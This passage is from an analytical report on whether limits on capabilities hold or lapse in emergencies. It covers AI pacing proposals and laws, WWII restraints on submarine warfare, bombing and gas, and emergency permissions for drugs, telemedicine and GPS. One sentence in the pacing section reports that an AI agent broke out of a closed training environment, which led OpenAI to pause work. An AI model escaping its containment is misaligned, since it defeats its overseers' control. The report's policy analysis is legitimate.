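| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Inspect a model, restrict its sale, and fine its maker up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

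California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own published framework, so promises that used to depend on reputation now carry a legal penalty. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A silent deletion like OpenAI's in 2024 would therefore be unlawful if it materially changed such a framework. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require it to keep that commitment.

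The fines are also small compared with the cost of a pause. In the notation above, a $1 million penalty adds very little to *L* for a company with billions in revenue. A European fine of 3% of turnover adds much more, and an order restricting sales could make breaking the rules pointless. Of the three laws, only the European one can force a company to keep a finished model from customers.

All three can be bypassed in an emergency. The EU act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets national authorities permit certain high-risk systems before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. This resembles an emergency use authorisation, but it covers products such as AI for policing or infrastructure rather than general-purpose models.

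SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a Pentagon contract could override part of it without a declared emergency. Under general emergency laws, California's governor can also suspend statutes if strict compliance would hinder the response to an emergency, and New York's governor has a similar power for limited periods. A governor would have little reason to suspend a duty to publish documents, but might suspend other provisions if an incident report or a lawsuit were delaying help with a disaster.

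A law is harder to abandon than a pledge. A named official usually needs legal grounds to suspend a law, and the decision may be open to challenge in court. Managers at Google or Anthropic could change a pledge by approving new wording.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In autumn 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began to ask for shared limits on the pace of development. The main reason companies gave for dropping their earlier pledges was that they would be holding back alone, and shared limits would address that. Whether the limits would survive a crisis depends largely on who could suspend them and on what grounds.

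The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one agreement the companies have already signed, is the weakest. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the results.

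Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way. Any company could stop complying without permission or a reason. The accord also sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly, so it contains little that could be suspended in a crisis.

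OpenAI has proposed a ceiling. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies measure progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text before it goes through later training, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next word fragments.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which companies would not cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. It also reports OpenAI figures showing that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

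OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. The limits they propose would be "evolving", and companies could pass each threshold by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

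A limit that loosens only when safeguards improve could still hold for years. OpenAI has also shown some willingness to stop work despite the drawbacks. Constantin reports that in September the company paused work on its strongest models because one of its AI agents had broken out of a closed training environment. But until someone specifies where the first limit lies, a company gives up almost nothing by supporting it. Time-inconsistent promises, which the maker will later have reason to break, look best at this stage.

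The trigger would also be hard to verify. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan noted on 4 December that companies' scores are not comparable, because each company measures perplexity on its own private code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability because o1 gained its advantage in later training. A company under pressure could therefore stay below the ceiling while continuing to make its models more capable. Kaplan warned that a cap on early training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

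In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress pass legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

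Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is another voluntary promise, and only the company can judge when it applies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training.

The proposed waiting period has practical advantages over a ceiling. An inspector with access to a company's records could check the dates, and a wait of at most three months is a much smaller burden than an open-ended pause. Defining when a model is "much stronger" and what counts as helping to build another would still be difficult.

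Under Amodei's plan, the government would probably hold the power to suspend the limit, so a company could not exempt itself because a rival had launched something new. This might not help in a war, when the officials deciding whether to shorten the wait could be the ones who wanted the new model. Congress could require them to give written reasons and set an end date for any waiver, but it would first have to pass the law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, and David Sacks has called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their favour.

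## Why do some limits break in a crisis while others hold?

In the Second World War, governments broke some limits within hours, broke others after months, and kept others throughout the war. The United States ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain approved a bombing campaign against Germany more than eight months into the war and bombed Berlin after almost a year. Neither Britain nor Germany ordered a gas attack on the other, though both had stocks of gas and prepared for a gas war.

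More recent cases are hard to compare because a chancellor deciding on missiles and a regulator deciding on a drug fear different mistakes. Britain and Germany both had to decide whether to keep all three limits during World War II, so different stakes cannot explain why some limits broke and others held. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) uses documents from Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to look for the explanation. Legro's earlier article, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), examines accidents that broke a limit or nearly did.

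Between the wars, governments had singled out these three kinds of warfare as inhumane. Rules agreed in London in 1930 banned submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of those on board. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas. No treaty covered bombing, but when war broke out, Britain and Germany agreed to spare undefended civilians and cities.

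| Limit | Who lifted it | When | Time since the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | Germany, against Britain | Largely by October 1939 | About a month |
| Submarine rules | Britain, against Germany | Spring 1940 | Six to nine months |
| Submarine rules | United States, against Japan | 7 December 1941 | 4.5 hours |
| Bombing of the enemy's homeland | Britain | 15 May 1940 | 255 days |
| Bombing of the enemy's capital | Britain | 25 August 1940 | 357 days |
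| First use of gas | Neither Britain nor Germany | Not before Germany's surrender | At least 2,074 days |

The count runs from Britain's declaration of war on 3 September 1939, except in the American case, where it runs from Pearl Harbor.

### The submarine order and the torpedoes

American naval officers had detested unrestricted submarine warfare when Germany practised it in the First World War, but they dropped their own limit on it quickly in 1941 because they had settled the question beforehand. According to the Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct*, the navy was planning such a campaign against Japan while lawyers and the Naval War College were still arguing over draft instructions. On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, promised Admiral Thomas Hart of the Asiatic Fleet to authorise it as soon as war began. Almost none of the four and a half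 hours it took to drop the limit was therefore spent deciding.

Historians disagree about whether Hart waited for permission. The Naval Submarine League says he issued his own order two hours after the attack, without consulting anyone. But HistoryNet's review of Joel Holwitt's book *Execute Against Japan* reports that the original message form and the fleet's war diary show that Hart sent his order after Stark's arrived. The documents are better evidence, so this is a case of a named official giving permission he had already promised.

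The submarines got permission within hours but waited about 22 months for a dependable torpedo. The navy's main torpedo, the Mark 14, ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and the firing pin of its contact exploder tended to fail on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, and the navy had done little realistic testing before the war because torpedoes were expensive. It corrected the depth in August 1942. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic exploder in June 1943, and submarines got reliable contact exploders that autumn.

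The crews had to adapt as well. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) describes submariners inventing new tactics mid-war and the navy removing some commanders who were not aggressive enough. The old rule may have contributed, because a navy that did not officially intend to attack merchant ships had little reason to practise doing so. American submarines sank roughly 180 Japanese merchant ships in 1942 and 600 in 1944. Better torpedoes account for only part of the increase, since the navy also had more submarines and was reading Japanese convoy messages.

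### How the limits on bombing gave way

On 7 May 1940 Winston Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Three days later Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, and Churchill became prime minister. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, possibly without approval. The government authorised the campaign on 15 May, five days after the invasion, ending a limit that had held for 255 days of war.

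Germany did not retaliate at first. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had acted rashly. On 24 August twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and refineries east of London hit the capital by mistake. They did little damage and killed four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set off for Berlin. On 7 September Germany began mass raids on London.

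Legro thinks Churchill used the raid on London partly as an excuse to bomb Berlin. A dozen aircraft doing light damage did not look like a deliberate change in German policy, and Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin in July, with 1 September as a planning date. There is little direct evidence for some historians' argument that he wanted to draw German bombers away from the Royal Air Force's airfields, and the British fighter force was in much better shape when he decided to bomb Berlin than it was two weeks later.

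### Why nobody seized on the gas incidents

Some incidents involving gas were at least as serious, and both sides played them down. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, killing several Germans. The German army assumed the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941, twelve German soldiers on the eastern front had mustard gas wounds, but the army decided it had too little evidence of a Soviet attack.

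The worst incident came in December 1943, when German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports, although they could have presented the incident as a German gas attack.

Legro's explanation is what he calls organisational culture, an armed service's beliefs and habits about the right way to fight. A service buys equipment, trains and plans for the kind of war it believes in. In an emergency, political leaders mostly have to choose from what it has prepared. The Royal Air Force had long believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. Hugh Trenchard, who led it in the 1920s, put the effect of bombing on morale at twenty times its material effect. The German air force mainly prepared to support troops on the ground, so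 it had less interest in using a British raid as a reason to bomb cities.

Neither the British nor the German army liked gas in the Second World War. British officers remembered that it had complicated the battlefield in the First World War and let civilian chemists interfere. German commanders wanted fast advances, and gas would have strained their supply lines and slowed their own troops. When Churchill asked in July 1944 for a study of using gas on Germany, his chiefs of staff advised against it. The air force did not want to give up bomb loads of explosives and incendiaries, which it thought were already working.

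The submarine accidents fit the theory especially well. On the first evening of the war with Britain, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people, despite clear weather and strict orders to spare passenger ships. Its captain had trained to attack shipping aggressively. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop and search her, as the rules required, but the liner escaped when a German aircraft appeared. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk her without warning.

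Legro compares his explanation, organisational culture, with three others in seven cases. One attributes escalation to the chance and confusion of war, and another to each side's fear of a surprise attack. The third holds that military bureaucracies usually press to use whatever they have routines for. By his scoring, organisational culture predicts all seven outcomes and the bureaucratic theory predicts three. Chance and fear of surprise each predict two out of six, because he leaves one case undecided for both.

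The perfect score should count for less because Legro already knew what each service had done when he judged its culture. A good deal of his own evidence also points to fear. In 1940, the War Office wanted to keep quiet about any Italian use of gas in Ethiopia, because protesting without retaliating might show Germany that Britain was afraid of a gas war.

The American submarine order only partly fits his theory. By his account, the US Navy largely ignored the submarine between the wars, despite its potential value against Japan. Yet it lifted the limit faster than Germany, whose submariners had built their whole doctrine around attacking trade. The prepared plan explains why permission came so quickly, but the navy's habits explain much better why its crews were slow to use it.

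### Fear of an answer in kind

The usual explanation for why neither side used gas is that each expected the other to retaliate with it. Germany had nerve agents and the Allies had none, but Hitler's advisers believed the Allies had them too, and a mistaken belief like this can deter as well as a correct one.

Japan's conduct supports this explanation. According to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, Japan began making gas secretly in 1929 and used it extensively in China, which could not retaliate with gas. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army in southern China use gas. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff expressly forbade its use. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) presumes that Japan's leaders feared retaliation by Western countries.

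Fear of retaliation explains less about city bombing. Both sides could retaliate, and Churchill argued against a bombing campaign because he believed Germany could do so more effectively, yet he approved the campaign eight days later. Fear probably helped the limit hold through the quiet first months of the war, when Britain had more to lose by starting, but the limit broke after Germany invaded France.

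Fear of retaliation explains even less about submarines. By October 1939 Germany was already attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, so Britain had little left to deter by obeying the rules. Yet Britain didn't abandon the rules in its own attacks on German shipping until spring 1940. That delay fits Legro's account, in which the British navy thought in terms of battleships and regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers.

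Price and Tannenwald raise a more basic objection in *Norms and Deterrence*. They ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which also killed people horribly, when soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against most other new weapons. Their best example is the American war against Japan, where the United States did not use gas even though it might have been very effective against troops in caves and tunnels and, in their view, there was no threat of retaliation.

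Price and Tannenwald probably overstate this. Japan had gas and could have used more of it on America's Chinese allies. For most of the war, American use in the Pacific might also have led Germany to use gas in Europe. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* emphasises how much the alliance controlled American policy. After Germany surrendered, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japan. The war ended a few months later without it, so nobody knows how long the limit would have lasted.

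### Moral stigma

Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that people had come to regard gas as illegitimate, and that any explanation of why armies did not use it must include this taboo. Accident played a large part in how the taboo arose. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one, mainly because they thought the ban mattered little. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the army's gas specialists exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened the public into supporting a stricter ban.

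In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price doubts that death by gas is necessarily worse than death by other weapons. He still wants to keep the taboo on gas, though he admits it has helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal.

Stigma alone cannot explain why the three limits fared differently, because people condemned all three kinds of warfare. Legal force does not explain the difference either. The submarine rules were in a treaty that Britain and Germany had both reaffirmed in 1936, yet Germany broke them within weeks of the war starting. The limit on bombing cities lasted longer, although it rested on an informal agreement. The Nazi leadership is also unlikely to have had moral scruples about gas, since it was murdering millions of people, many of them in gas chambers.

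A better version of the argument is that the stigma limited preparation before the war. Because politicians and the public treated gas as different from other weapons, armies bought less of it and seldom included it in their plans. When war came, fewer people had a professional interest in using it. Legro attributes this unreadiness to the military's own preferences, while Price and Tannenwald trace part of it to law and public opinion, and both explanations can be true of the same army.

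Nuclear weapons are a good test of stigma because it developed after their first use. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima 21 days after testing its first one, and most Americans approved. Over the next decade it had a near-monopoly on the weapon but used none in Korea or in the crises over Berlin and Dien Bien Phu. *The Nuclear Taboo* attributes much of this restraint to a growing taboo. Fear of retaliation was weaker then than it later became, but Price and Tannenwald concede that a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military value and luck also played a part.

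### Window and the proximity fuze

The Allies also held back two inventions to keep the enemy from copying them. "Window" was the British name for strips of metal foil, cut to about half the wavelength of German radar. A cloud of them produced so many echoes that operators could not pick out the bombers. It was ready by about spring 1942, but British commanders worried that German bombers would use it to blind Britain's night defences. Germany had made the same discovery, and for over a year both sides kept it secret for the same reason.

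The British delay lasted about 15 months. By mid-1943 Britain was getting radar that was harder to confuse with foil, and Germany had few bombers to spare for attacks on Britain. Churchill approved Window in July, and the air force first used it over Hamburg on the night of the 24th. It lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent, or about 1.5%, compared with around 6% on earlier raids on the city. The limit ended when British leaders decided that they had less to fear from a German copy, not in response to a sudden emergency.

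The proximity fuze was a small radio in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell close to a target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an exact time setting. The US Navy first shot down an aircraft with one on 5 January 1943. Shells that failed to explode at sea sank out of reach, but German engineers might have recovered one on land and copied the fuze to use against Allied bombers. The Allied chiefs therefore kept it away from the European battlefield. They made an exception in the summer of 1944 for guns defending England against V-1 flying bombs, because any duds fell in the sea or on friendly soil.

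That autumn senior officers approved the fuze for artillery on the Continent and planned to introduce it around Christmas. The German attack in the Ardennes on 16 December brought the date forward by about a week. The army got to use the fuze within days of the attack, but more than 23 months after its first success at sea. As with the submarine order, the quick response depended on a decision that senior officers had made before the emergency, and this time the ammunition worked. By then Germany also had little time left to copy the fuze.

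### Conditions that favour release

Five conditions seem to make a quick release more likely:

1. Those in charge see the capability as a remedy for the emergency and not as its cause.
2. It is ready, and people have rehearsed using it.
3. A named official can permit it.
4. The enemy cannot answer in kind.
5. Substitutes exist.

The last condition, whether a substitute exists, can either weaken a limit or protect it. If a rival already offers the same thing, keeping the limit achieves little, as OpenAI found when two students published their own copy of GPT-2. But a different way of doing the same job can reduce the need to break the limit. British air commanders turned down gas partly because they had explosives and incendiaries, and fibre-optic cables let Ukrainian drone pilots stay in control despite jamming. The table counts only equivalent products as substitutes, because only they clearly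 favour release.

| Condition | Ukraine: drones that choose human targets | United States: Jynneos vaccine for mpox | Germany: Taurus missiles for Ukraine | Google: LaMDA chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Reportedly still banned in June 2026 | New uses authorised on the day of the declaration | Withheld | Public access 111 days after ChatGPT's launch |
| Seen as a remedy | By some | Yes | By Ukraine, but Berlin feared a wider war | Yes, for Google's business |
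| Ready and rehearsed | Only for tests | Yes, with limited stocks | Missiles ready, Ukrainian crews untrained | Nearly |
| Named official can permit | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No answer in kind | No, Russia builds drones too | Yes | No, Russia could strike back at Germany | No, OpenAI could improve ChatGPT |
| Equivalent available | No | Only in part | Yes, from Britain and France | Yes, ChatGPT |

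The vaccine case fits best and the Taurus missile case worst. Germany's fear of being drawn into the war apparently outweighed several favourable conditions, so simply counting conditions would be misleading.

Google fits badly for a different reason. It released its chatbot even though OpenAI was certain to respond. Holding back to avoid starting a race makes sense only until someone else starts one, and after ChatGPT's launch Google could no longer prevent a race by waiting. This might also explain why fear of retaliation did so little to protect London after British bombers had reached Berlin.

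Limits tend to last when no named official can lift them, though having such an official does not guarantee that a limit will be lifted. Swiss ministers could not approve Gepard ammunition without a new law, and no single official could have started deliberate-infection trials for COVID vaccines. Both limits lasted well into the emergency. Churchill had the authority to press for poison gas but did not get it.

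How ready a capability is mainly affects how useful it is once released. Hydroxychloroquine was in stock when the FDA authorised it, but nobody had shown that it helped COVID patients. American submarines in 1942 also had torpedoes they could use at once, but the navy took almost two years to make them reliable.

Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions on military use, even though its chief executive could have dropped them and rival suppliers were available. This case also fits the five conditions poorly. None of them measures how strongly the people behind a limit believe in it.

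## Do emergency permissions end when the emergency does?

Some emergency permissions end soon after the emergency, but others last for years or become permanent. The US military restored its accuracy limit on civilian GPS about four months after the 1991 Gulf War. The US health department will not end its permission for emergency COVID-19 drugs until June 2027, four years after the public health emergency ended. In December 2026, the US government made permanent a version of a pandemic rule that lets doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video.

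### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known explanation of why emergency measures last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs argued that governments grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back, like a ratchet that turns in one direction and catches in the other. Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, describes five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate.
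2. A crisis arrives, the public calls on officials to "do something", and government expands.
3. The expansion reaches its peak.
4. Government gives up some of its new size and powers.
5. Ordinary growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis.

The ratchet effect is the gap between that higher level and the level ordinary growth alone would have produced. Higgs counted the range of a government's powers as well as its budget and staff, because a small agency can have a lot of power over people's lives.

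In his view, a crisis is not enough unless people also believe that government ought to act. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment rose to 18%, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local governments and charity. A crisis can also change what people believe. If officials withdraw some emergency measures, the public may worry less about the ones that remain.

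After the Second World War, the US government quickly dismantled much of its machinery for controlling the economy. It kept an effective income tax system and a large foreign aid programme, among other things, according to a book summary by its publisher, the Independent Institute.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to the size of its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914.

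The objection matters because nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the crisis. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials and adds two a year. A war raises the number to 180, and five years after the war began it has fallen to 130. At the old rate the ministry would have had 110, so the war seems to have added 20 officials permanently. But if the ministry would have added four a year even without the war, it would have had 120, and the ratchet effect is only 10 officials.

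Higgs wrote about powers that governments take for themselves, but many emergency permissions let companies or doctors do something that a rule used to forbid. The same pattern could still occur if a government restores only part of the old rule.

### What happened after 850 states of emergency

In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt measured how quickly civil liberties and the quality of institutions returned to their earlier levels after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, and some countries may never have recovered in practice.

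A state of emergency can also lead to constitutional changes that remain in force after it ends. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) recounts how President Erdogan of Turkey declared an emergency after the failed coup of July 2016, which enabled him to change the constitution and give the presidency more power.

Unlawful emergencies seem to be a minority. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. This figure includes emergencies that exceeded their maximum term, but also cases where governments declared an emergency improperly or went beyond their emergency powers. But a government can keep an emergency going for years without breaking any law if the constitution allows repeated renewals.

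At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher where constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency and, surprisingly, where the rule of law was better. A country's good record in normal times is therefore weak evidence that it will use emergency powers lawfully.

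*Autocratization by Decree*, a study by Lührmann and Rooney of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so a 4% risk would become 7%. It is hard to know how much of the increase the emergency itself caused, because governments often declare emergencies when a country is already in trouble.

### The last COVID-19 authorisations

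By the end of July 2023, the FDA had fully approved five of the 23 COVID-19 products that Edo and colleagues followed. Thirteen still had only emergency authorisation, and the FDA had revoked or discontinued the authorisations for the other five. The US public health emergency had ended on 11 May, but the authorisations depended on a separate declaration by the health secretary, which stayed in force.

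The FDA could even issue new emergency authorisations. In March 2024, ten months after the public health emergency ended, it authorised Pemgarda, an antibody that helps protect people with weakened immune systems from COVID.

On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of COVID drugs. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*, the declaration allowing that use ends on 29 June 2027, along with every COVID authorisation still on the agency's list. Emergency permission for medical devices ends earlier, on 26 December 2026. Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the health department acted because approved treatments are now broadly available, and set the transition periods to give companies time to seek ordinary approval.

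By 2026 most of the thirteen products had already left the FDA's list of authorised drugs. Six COVID products remained on it, including two that the FDA had approved for adults but not for children:

| Product | First authorised | Ordinary FDA approval | Permission that ends in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | November 2020 | For adults in hospital with COVID, and for arthritis | Use in children in hospital with COVID |
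| Paxlovid | December 2021 | For adults at high risk from COVID | Use in high-risk children aged 12 and over |
| Molnupiravir, an antiviral | December 2021 | None | All general use |
| Anakinra | November 2022 | For other diseases only | Use against COVID |
| Vilobelimab | April 2023 | None | All general use |
| Pemgarda | March 2024 | None | All general use |

Doctors will probably still be able to prescribe baricitinib, Paxlovid and anakinra for the uses that lose permission, because all three are approved for other uses. The makers of the other three products will lose their general permission to supply them unless the FDA approves the products first. This may most affect people who take Pemgarda. They use it to avoid infection because vaccines are unlikely to protect them well, and approved treatments would only partly replace it.

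Whether a product stays authorized after the emergency also depends on the country. Edo and colleagues found that Japan and the European Union used special forms of approval that continue after the emergency, while American and British emergency permissions end with it. The same drug could therefore remain on sale in Europe after its American permission had lapsed.

### Prescribing controlled drugs by video

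In 2008 Congress passed a law that generally required doctors to see a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The law was named after Ryan Haight, whose death led to it. He died at 18 of an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin, which he had bought from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The law also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) create a special registration for doctors who worked by video, but the agency had not done so when the pandemic began.

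In March 2020 the DEA temporarily allowed doctors to prescribe these drugs without an in-person examination. It then extended the permission four times. The fourth extension came on 31 December 2025, the day the third was due to expire, and ran for another year (DEA, 2025).

By then many patients relied on the arrangement. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, warned that ending it would disrupt care for thousands of people. Khurana described a patient in rural Nevada who might have to drive six hours to continue treatment (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*).

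The DEA proposed a permanent system in January 2025 and received 6,475 comments. It published the final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the temporary permission continues until 15 August to give doctors time to register.

Most eligible doctors who register will be able to prescribe Schedule III to V drugs, which are less strictly controlled, to patients they have never met in person. Psychiatrists and some other specialists can also prescribe Schedule II drugs, such as Adderall for attention disorders. Doctors must check state databases of patients' earlier prescriptions. The DEA proposed a nationwide check but dropped it as impracticable after reading comments on the proposal.

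DEA (2026) defends the rule as a balance between access to care and preventing the diversion of drugs to illegal use. Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, reports that telehealth lobbyists say some provisions could reduce access. Both descriptions are plausible, because the new rule is stricter than the emergency permission but looser than the practice before the pandemic. As in Higgs's ratchet, policy moved only part of the way back after the crisis, but here the government gave up some control instead of gaining it.

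### The accuracy limit on civilian GPS

On 25 March 1990 the US military began deliberately adding errors to the GPS signals that civilians used, so that enemies could not use the system's full accuracy. This limit, called Selective Availability, put positions off by around 100 metres, though authorised military receivers could remove the errors.

Less than five months later, Iraq invaded Kuwait. American troops had to navigate a desert with few landmarks, and the military did not have enough GPS receivers. The Pentagon granted a waiver that let the Army buy commercial ones, and its GPS office ordered more than 8,000, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Evolution of GPS*. Ordinary commercial receivers could not remove the errors, so the limit would have misled American soldiers too.

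The US military set the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals to zero in September 1990, according to *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, a government briefing from 2000. *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, from the test-equipment maker Spirent, puts the change in August. Iraq had invaded Kuwait at the beginning of August, so the switch-on took at most two months from the invasion. The military restored the error on 1 July 1991, after the war, which it could do by sending a command to the satellites. The civilian market was still small, so few people outside the armed forces relied on the better signal.

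The war then gave the civilian market its biggest boost. By 2000, GPS products and services were worth more than $8 billion a year worldwide. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a 1996 presidential directive set out a plan to end the limit by 2006, with yearly reports to the president from 2000. President Clinton ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000, years before that deadline and when there was no emergency.

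The government gave two main reasons. The military was developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without making it worse for everyone else. Civilians were also getting around the limit with differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known location measures the error and broadcasts a correction. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a system, correcting errors that another part of the government had added.

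The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the government an obvious reason to bring back the limit on civilian GPS accuracy. Six days later it announced that its policy had not changed, and it reaffirmed civilian access to GPS in March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website. A future president could not restore the limit on those satellites with a simple command.

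### What makes a permission lapse or stay

An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to extend a permission, but it doesn't guarantee that the permission will end. The DEA's temporary rules had expiry dates and the health secretary's declaration on COVID drugs had none, yet both permissions will have lasted about seven years. When a deadline approaches, officials may find it easier to grant another year than to explain to patients why they can no longer get their medicine.

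An emergency permission with no deadline can stay in force without anyone deciding to keep it. The FDA authorised an injector against nerve agents in April 2017 and still listed the authorisation in 2026, after amending it four times. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* finds a similar weakness in constitutions, which cover how an emergency starts in much more detail than how it must end.

A renewal requirement works better if whoever wants the permission has to make the case for it. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines last one year at a time, so a company cannot keep an approval just because officials forget to review it. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator is willing to refuse renewal.

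An emergency permission is much easier to withdraw when users have an approved alternative, particularly one that costs them no more. The FDA approved Paxlovid for adults in May 2023, and from March 2024 pharmacies could no longer dispense the stock packaged for emergency use. Adults kept access to the drug, so they had little reason to object to losing the emergency version.

Visible harm can end a permission fastest, as when the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine within three months. The harm from careless online prescribing is harder to see because it is spread across many patients and doctors. Haight's death made it visible by giving Congress a single, easily understood case of prescribing without an examination.

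Emergency permissions probably last mainly because users come to depend on them. The number of these users tends to grow with time, so officials can withdraw a permission most easily in its first months. The military could restore the limit on GPS accuracy in 1991 with little disruption to civilians, but by 2001 drivers, airlines and shipping companies were using the accurate signal. Germany would probably find it harder to stop arming Ukraine now than in the spring of 2022.

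Regulators can turn an emergency permission into an ordinary approval when there is evidence that it worked, as they did for baricitinib and Paxlovid. For other permissions, the evidence is often just that nothing obviously went wrong, which is less convincing if nobody was tracking problems. The DEA's new rule does not require pharmacies to report their data on video prescriptions until 2028, or doctors to report theirs until 2032. By then, some patients will have been getting controlled drugs prescribed by video for almost twelve years.

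## How can one forecast deployment after a shock?

A forecaster can split the question into four smaller ones: how likely the shock is, whether people will then see the capability as a remedy, how soon someone will permit an exception, and how much longer wide use will take. Past cases help most with the middle two, but only if the forecaster also counts the limits that held. In twelve cases with usable dates, the median limit lasted 17 days counting only those that gave way, and 255 days counting them all.

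### A chain of four probabilities

The four answers multiply:

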